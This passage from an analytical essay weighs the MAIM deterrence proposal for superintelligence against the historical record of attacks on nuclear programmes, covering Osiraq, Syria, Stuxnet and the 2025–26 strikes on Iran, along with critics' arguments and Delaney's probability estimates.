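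| India | Pakistan | 1984 | No |
| North Korea | United States and South Korea | 1991–94 | No |
| Syria | Israel | 2007 | Yes |
| Iran | Israel and United States | 2025 and 2026 | Yes |

States attacked in none of the 3 cases where the target was a great power and in 3 of the 9 other cases. Luck could easily explain the difference. If the three attacks had been distributed at random among the twelve cases, there would have been a 38 percent chance that none fell on a great power. With a uniform prior, the 95 percent interval for the rate of attack runs from about 1 to 60 percent for great powers and from 12 to 65 percent for other states.

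Some entries are also debatable. Fuhrmann says only that some members of the American elite called for strikes on the Soviet Union, which may not mean that the government seriously considered them. The list probably omits other abandoned plans.

Evidence from inside the cases is more helpful. President Kennedy's options against China included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. The United States held back partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. American officials also feared the consequences of attacking North Korea, which wasn't a great power but could have started a large war. The consequences of fighting a country may matter more than whether it is a great power.

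*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010), a statistical study, seems to conflict with this. Fuhrmann and Kreps linked attacks to a history of violent conflict between the attacker and the target, and another team later reproduced that estimate from the original data and code. They also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation didn't deter attackers. But their data end in 2000, and most of the attacks in them were on weaker states or during wars. An average over such cases could hide a strong deterrent effect in the few where the target could do enormous damage.

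The United States and China had fought each other in Korea only about a decade before Kennedy considered an attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps linked this kind of past conflict to attacks, yet the United States held back.

In the usual MAIM scenario, the United States leads in AI and China threatens to sabotage it. The target would be a democracy with a large nuclear arsenal. The closest case in Fuhrmann's account is from 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor. That happened during a war, and the missiles landed nowhere near the reactor.

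Under a broader definition, the count is much higher. Research described by Lawfare finds 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942, with assassination the most common method. These attacks are closer to the covert steps that "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, favours over missile strikes. But there is no matching list of covert attacks that governments considered and rejected, so we can't calculate how often governments that considered one went ahead. Successful sabotage against a great power might also be missing from the count because it passed for an accident.

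### What the attacks achieved

MAIM also depends on sabotage delaying a project long enough to matter. The raid on Osiraq destroyed the reactor, and Iraq lost its French supplier. But Iraq then began a more determined effort to get a bomb, and was close to succeeding when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. Syria bulldozed what remained of its reactor after the Israeli raid of 2007.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as the precedent for covert sabotage. In *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, David Abecassis notes that the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

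Even officials with access to secret intelligence disagreed about how far open attacks had set back Iran's nuclear programme. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at "maybe a few months", while the director of national intelligence said Iran would need years to rebuild.

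Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) notes that President Trump spoke of an imminent nuclear threat months after Washington had described Iran's main facilities as "obliterated". If the threat was imminent, the first campaign had held it off for less than a year. But Trump gave no evidence that Iran was developing a weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said he saw no structured programme to make one.

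The second campaign may have achieved more. The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026) describes a satellite image analysis that found the strikes had greatly lengthened Iran's path to a bomb. Yet Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that Iran might still have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if it were processed further. Both could be right, since workshops are easier to destroy than a stockpile whose location is uncertain.

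The fighting also spread well beyond nuclear sites. The strikes of February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). A ceasefire began in April, but in October the American vice president was still setting terms for ending the war. This shows that a campaign against a weapons programme can grow into a much larger war within a year. Under MAIM, an agreed ladder of escalation is meant to keep such attacks limited. There was no such agreement with Iran, so the war doesn't show that one would fail.

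These cases are weaker evidence about deterrence, which is how MAIM is supposed to work. Syria built its reactor even though Israel had bombed Iraq's, and Iran seems to have responded to the danger by hiding and dispersing its facilities. But a government that never started a programme because it feared an attack wouldn't appear in the table. Fearon described the same selection effect in crises.

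### How AI differs from a nuclear programme

Critics of MAIM have listed many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The ones that matter most affect whether a rival could notice a dangerous project, decide to attack and succeed in time.

**Visibility.** Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that developers could hide a project underground or spread it across several sites. A rival that could see a data centre still might not know how capable its models were. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for spies to get in.

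Hendrycks and colleagues add that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Iran's experience suggests that even if a threat encourages a state to accept inspections, carrying out the threat can end them. IAEA inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites until the bombing began on 13 June 2025, the day they had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (November 2026) reported that Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, and that the agency didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was.

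A state that threatens sabotage has to decide what would trigger it. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Abecassis objects that AI will take over research gradually, so a developer could keep taking small steps without any one of them seeming to justify an attack. A red line at full automation would also come very late.

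Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the US power grid. But this is weak evidence that deterrence worked, since rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid anyway.

Nuclear programmes are easier to measure than AI research, but governments still disagree about what the measurements mean. Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, a short step from the roughly 90 percent needed for weapons. Israel and the United States thought that was too close, while the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. States would probably find it even harder to agree on how much AI research is too much.

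**Private developers.** Governments ran the nuclear programmes in the table, but private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. A threat from China would have to persuade the US government to restrain those companies. Abecassis suggests that officials might instead let them continue, for fear of losing the race. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks an attack would make the government take a more active role.

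The raid on Osiraq is a partial precedent for involving outsiders, because it led France, the reactor's supplier, to withdraw. Hendrycks and Khoja note that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. But France was helping a foreign customer, whereas an American chip company might not treat an attack on the United States as a reason to stop selling there.

**Speed.** Israel proposed a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1977 and had until 1981 to act. Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion might move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. The nuclear record can't settle this, because the answer depends on how quickly automated research could improve AI. If the recursion took only a few months, a rival would need to have its sabotage ready in advance, and the preparations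 might look like the start of an attack.

The same data centre can train a dangerous model and run ordinary services for millions of customers. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger.

History gives some support to the view that civilian status wouldn't protect a data centre from attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, which was officially civilian and under international safeguards, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the power station that Iran was building at Bushehr. But a strike on a large American data centre could interrupt hospitals and businesses, and the United States has nuclear weapons.

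AI can also survive an attack in ways that a reactor can't, because developers can restore a model from a saved copy and continue training elsewhere. Abecassis reports that in exercises where people played the United States and China, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. He acknowledges that the sample was small, and players' choices are weak evidence of what governments would do.

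A defender could also copy a rival's work instead of destroying it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if China could steal American models, it might stay close enough not to need sabotage. In a comment on their essay, a supporter of MAIM replied that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. Counting theft as sabotage makes MAIM easier to defend, but a state can gain from stealing a model even if it has no interest in stopping a race.

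### Would China risk a war?

A visible attack raises the risk of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Stronger nuclear deterrence between the two countries therefore makes the more violent forms of MAIM less credible.

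Strategists faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Ferguson recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that the threat of all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be credible. The United States later moved to "flexible response", which gave it options short of such a war. MAIM's escalation ladder, which begins with spying and quiet sabotage, is meant to give states similar options for AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the danger of war comes from the race for superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They may be right that states would consider sabotage anyway. If so, their proposals for inspections and clearer communication could reduce the danger, even if the threat of sabotage isn't enough to stop a race. But that is a more modest claim than saying MAIM will prevent a bid for dominance.

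Delaney, writing after their September 2025 reply, divides the argument into three premises and gives each a probability:

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Most relevant history |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | None close enough to give a rate |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | Attacks on weapons programmes |
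| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | Crises between nuclear powers |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require that, because each estimate is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

A relevance weight can show how far the record of attacks should change the second estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that Delaney's 60 percent is worth five imaginary cases, three of which involve successful sabotage. None of the three great-power cases led to an attack, so adding them at full weight lowers the estimate to 3 in 8, or 38 percent. Adding them at a weight of 0.25 lowers it only to 52 percent. The chance that all three premises hold would then be 16 percent at full weight, or 22 percent at a weight of 0.25.

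There are good reasons to choose the lower weight. The three cases concern open attacks, while Delaney's premise also covers cyberattacks. Delaney presumably knew about Cold War restraint when choosing 60 percent, so giving those cases full weight could count the same evidence twice. A government that feared losing all its power might also accept risks that Kennedy would not.

Better evidence about sabotage could still matter a great deal, mostly if it pointed against a delay. If we were certain that China would not delay American AI by six months, the total would fall to zero, but even if we were certain that it would, Delaney's other estimates would limit the total to 42 percent.
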